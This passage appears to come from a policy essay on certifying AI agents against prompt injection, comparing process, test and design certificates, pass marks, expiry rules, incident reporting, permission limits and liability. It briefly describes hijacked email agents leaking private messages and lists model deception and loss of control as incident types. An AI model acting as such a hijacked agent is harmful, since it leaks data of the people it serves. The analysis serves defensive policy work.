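The public descriptions of the certificate are much broader than the checks. BSI says it helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". The Cloud Security Alliance will let certified companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry of suppliers' security practices. The Alliance says the certification signals "independent validation of the AI agent via quarterly red-teaming", as well as good governance. An agent that is secure enough to sort newsletters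 but not nearly secure enough to pay invoices would carry the same mark in both jobs.

### Three certificates for one email agent

A certificate can attest that a company followed a process, that a system resisted attacks within a stated budget on a stated date, or that the system's design makes some damaging action impossible. The table gives an invented example of each for an agent that reads incoming mail, searches old messages and drafts replies.

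| Certificate | Wording | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "In March 2027 an auditor found that the company tests its email agent before each release, logs the agent's actions and has a plan for incidents." | Somebody is responsible for security and will probably notice some attacks. Nothing about how often attacks succeed. |
| Test | "In March 2027 outside testers who knew the defences made up to 50 adaptive attempts in each of 200 scenarios. Version 4.2 leaked a private message in 6." | Similar attackers with a similar budget would succeed in roughly 3 per cent of similar scenarios. Nothing about later versions or stronger attackers. |
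| Design | "The agent cannot send data outside the company. Ordinary software rejects outside addresses and blocks its other connections to the internet." | A hijacked agent can't leak messages to an outsider by any route the auditor checked. It could still mislead a colleague. |

The 3 per cent failure rate in the test certificate is an estimate based on 6 failures in 200 independent scenarios. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 per cent, and the certificate should give that range.

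An auditor can check the design claim without knowing how to write a prompt injection. The auditor takes direct control of the agent's tools, as though the model had already been hijacked, and tries to send a message out. This test follows from David C's advice that an injection could do as much harm as giving an attacker direct access to those tools. The result doesn't depend on which model the agent uses or how good the jailbreak is.

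The auditor may still overlook a route, as several developers have done with their own products. A design certificate should therefore list the routes the auditor tried.

A buyer may want all three certificates because each covers something different. The design certificate limits the worst loss, the test certificate helps to estimate how often the remaining losses will happen, and the process certificate gives some reason to think both will still be accurate in six months. If all three share a single "certified secure" badge, buyers may assume a product has the design certificate when it has only the process one.

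### A pass mark or a published result?

A regulator could require every agent to meet a pass mark, or require companies to publish their results and leave the decision to buyers. One argument for a pass mark is that it would protect people who neither choose the agent nor read its test report, such as patients whose clinic uses one. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other groups argue that the government should set binding standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". A pass mark would also stop careless vendors from undercutting careful ones on price.

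The argument for requiring disclosure rather than a pass mark is that the same score can be fine in one use and disastrous in another. A 3 per cent failure rate hardly matters for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. A pass mark also gives developers a target to train for, and attackers will switch to attacks that the test doesn't include.

Pass marks are also less exact than they look. Suppose an agent passes if attacks succeed in no more than 2 of 200 scenarios. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1 per cent would fail about a third of the time. An agent with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass about 6 per cent of the time. If its vendor ran four separate tests and showed only the best, the chance of a pass would rise to about 22 per cent. A regulator that wants a pass mark needs many more scenarios and has to require vendors to register each test before it starts.

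Disclosure is a better general rule than a pass mark, as long as everyone uses the same form and the same minimum attack budget. Pass marks make sense where an attack could seriously harm people who had no say in the choice of agent. Even there, regulators would do better to require that certain actions be impossible than to allow them below a set rate.

### Could strict rules drive out useful filters?

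A badly designed pass mark might leave the furniture shop with the chatbot worse off. Attacks cost the shop $20,000 a year without a filter, and a cheap filter that stopped half of them would save it $10,000. If the law allowed vendors to sell only filters that stop 99 per cent of adaptive attacks, that filter would disappear from the market. Few of the filters tested so far would meet that standard, so the shop would have no filter and would lose the saving.

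Strict reporting can have the same effect. A vendor that pays 500 skilled people to attack its product will find more failures than one that tests its product for an afternoon. If regulators or newspapers compare the two failure rates without accounting for how much effort went into each test, the more careful vendor looks worse and has a reason to test less.

This objection is strong against rules about the quality of filters, but much weaker against rules about what companies may claim for a filter and what they may rely on it for. A regulator can let anybody sell a filter that catches half of all attacks, require the vendor to disclose that rate, and forbid a hospital from treating the filter as a reason to let an agent change prescriptions. Nobody would lose a useful defence under such rules. Some vendors would lose sales, but only to customers who had overestimated the filter.

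The objection is also a reason for regulators to keep words like "appropriate" in the law, since a weak filter can be an appropriate part of a larger defence. The detail can go into guidance, which regulators can update more easily.

### When should a certificate expire?

A model can go through several versions before a one-year certificate expires, and a newer version may be easier to attack, as OpenAI found while testing GPT-6.2. Yet ETSI only recommends new tests after a major update. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a broader trigger, a "substantial modification", which includes adding a feature to a model if this calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving an agent access to a payments system changes it in the way that matters most to a buyer, even if its model stays the same.

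Retesting is expensive, though. If a full adaptive test costs $50,000 and a company updates its agent every month, testing each version would cost $600,000 a year. A large developer could afford that, but a small one might update less often. Some of the delayed updates would be security fixes, so the retesting rule would leave its customers less safe.

Each kind of certificate can have its own expiry rule. A process certificate can last a year, because companies change their procedures slowly. A design certificate should expire when the agent gets a new tool, permission or connection, but can stay valid when the model changes. A test certificate should expire when the model or the filter changes or after perhaps six months, whichever comes first, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

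For small changes, a company could automatically rerun a sample of old attacks and save the full test for a new model. It should also be free to release an urgent fix immediately and test it afterwards. Until the fix is tested, the company's public entry should read "changed since last test". This warns buyers and avoids the problem with the vanishing website seals, which alerted attackers to a specific failure.

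### Which attacks should companies report?

Incident reports can show failures that tests miss, but the current proposals would collect few reports about prompt injection. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. An injection that made an email agent leak a company's merger plans would probably not count, unless a regulator treated the hijacking as "loss of control". *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so companies would have good reason to find out exactly which incidents count.

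A wider reporting duty would help everyone who has to estimate a success rate. Reports from hundreds of companies would help explain why so few injections are on record, particularly if each report also stated how many documents or messages the company's agent handles.

There are good reasons not to require companies to disclose everything about attacks on their systems. A large provider may block millions of attempts, and a regulator would learn little from a list of them. Companies that monitor their agents closely will also report more incidents than companies that don't, so a public league table would rank the careful ones lower. Publishing details early can also help attackers.

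Operators should have to report successful attacks only if they caused a loss above a fixed amount, exposed private data or changed an important record. They should also report attacks that got past every filter and failed only because ordinary software blocked the action. These show how often the filters fail before anyone has lost money. The regulator could receive the details in confidence, publish totals and immediately warn other users of the same model. Operators can only report what they have recorded, so ETSI's requirement to log the actions of systems and users has to come first.

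### Limits on what an agent may do

ETSI's rule that an agent should have only the permissions it needs would protect better than any filter requirement if it clearly defined "needs". A vendor can say that its email agent needs to read outside mail, search old messages and send replies, because the product is meant to do these things. The agent would then comply with the rule while having every permission an attacker wants.

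David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company has no right to search its old messages, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. An auditor can check whether a product follows this rule without deciding what the product is for.

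The case against putting such a limit into law is that it would make many agents less useful, and some companies would knowingly accept the risk. The law might also keep the limit in place long after a technical solution had made it unnecessary. A company that risks only its own money can reasonably choose to accept that risk.

The choice is harder to defend when the losses fall on other people. Mandatory limits are most justified for agents that can move customers' money, release medical or legal records, or control physical equipment. A rule for these uses could forbid an outcome without prescribing how to prevent it. For example, it could require that text from an unauthorised outsider must not be able to cause a payment to a new account. A developer could comply by building a model with a provable boundary between instructions and data, if that becomes possible.

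Legislators may prefer to require human oversight because it sounds less restrictive. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The test in which people stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands suggests that "meaningful" will need a measurable definition. ETSI already requires companies to verify the technical measures behind human oversight if they count it as a safeguard. Companies could do so by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and publishing how many their staff stop.

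### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would shield AI developers from liability if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications.

The best argument for a legal shield is that, without one, honest testing can hurt a company in court. Suppose one vendor pays for a thorough test and learns that its agent leaks messages in 3 per cent of scenarios, while a competitor never tests. If the vendor's agent later leaks a message, a lawyer can show that the vendor knew about the weakness. A shield would remove this reason not to test and give small companies a clear idea of what they have to do.

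A certificate that shields a company from liability also removes a reason to do more than the minimum. Suppose a certified agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of a hijacking that would cost the company's customers $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The company could prevent this by narrowing the agent's permissions, at a cost of $5,000 a year. If it has to compensate its customers, narrowing the permissions saves it an average of $15,000 a year. If the certificate shields it from their claims, it would spend the $5,000 only to protect its reputation.

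The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", would give a regulator's other demands consequences. It also warns that the blueprint it reviewed states this only as a principle, which somebody still has to turn into a workable standard. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care. Courts would then have to decide what care was reasonable, much the same problem as deciding what is "appropriate".

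Prompt injection makes it harder to decide who should pay when an attack succeeds. The developer can train the model to resist, but the deployer decides whether the agent can reach the payments system. A deployer that pays nothing has less reason to limit the agent's powers, and a developer that pays nothing has less reason to disclose the model's weaknesses. It would be fairer for the deployer to compensate the victims first, then recover a share from the developer if the developer overstated the model's resistance or hid a known gap.

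Under this arrangement, a certificate could still reduce fines, but not compensation, and only for the version, permissions and attack budget it names. A company that gave its agent payment powers after the audit would lose this benefit, because the certificate wouldn't cover the new permissions. Courts could also refuse to treat a published failure rate alone as proof of negligence, so that a vendor who tested honestly wouldn't be worse off than one who didn't test.
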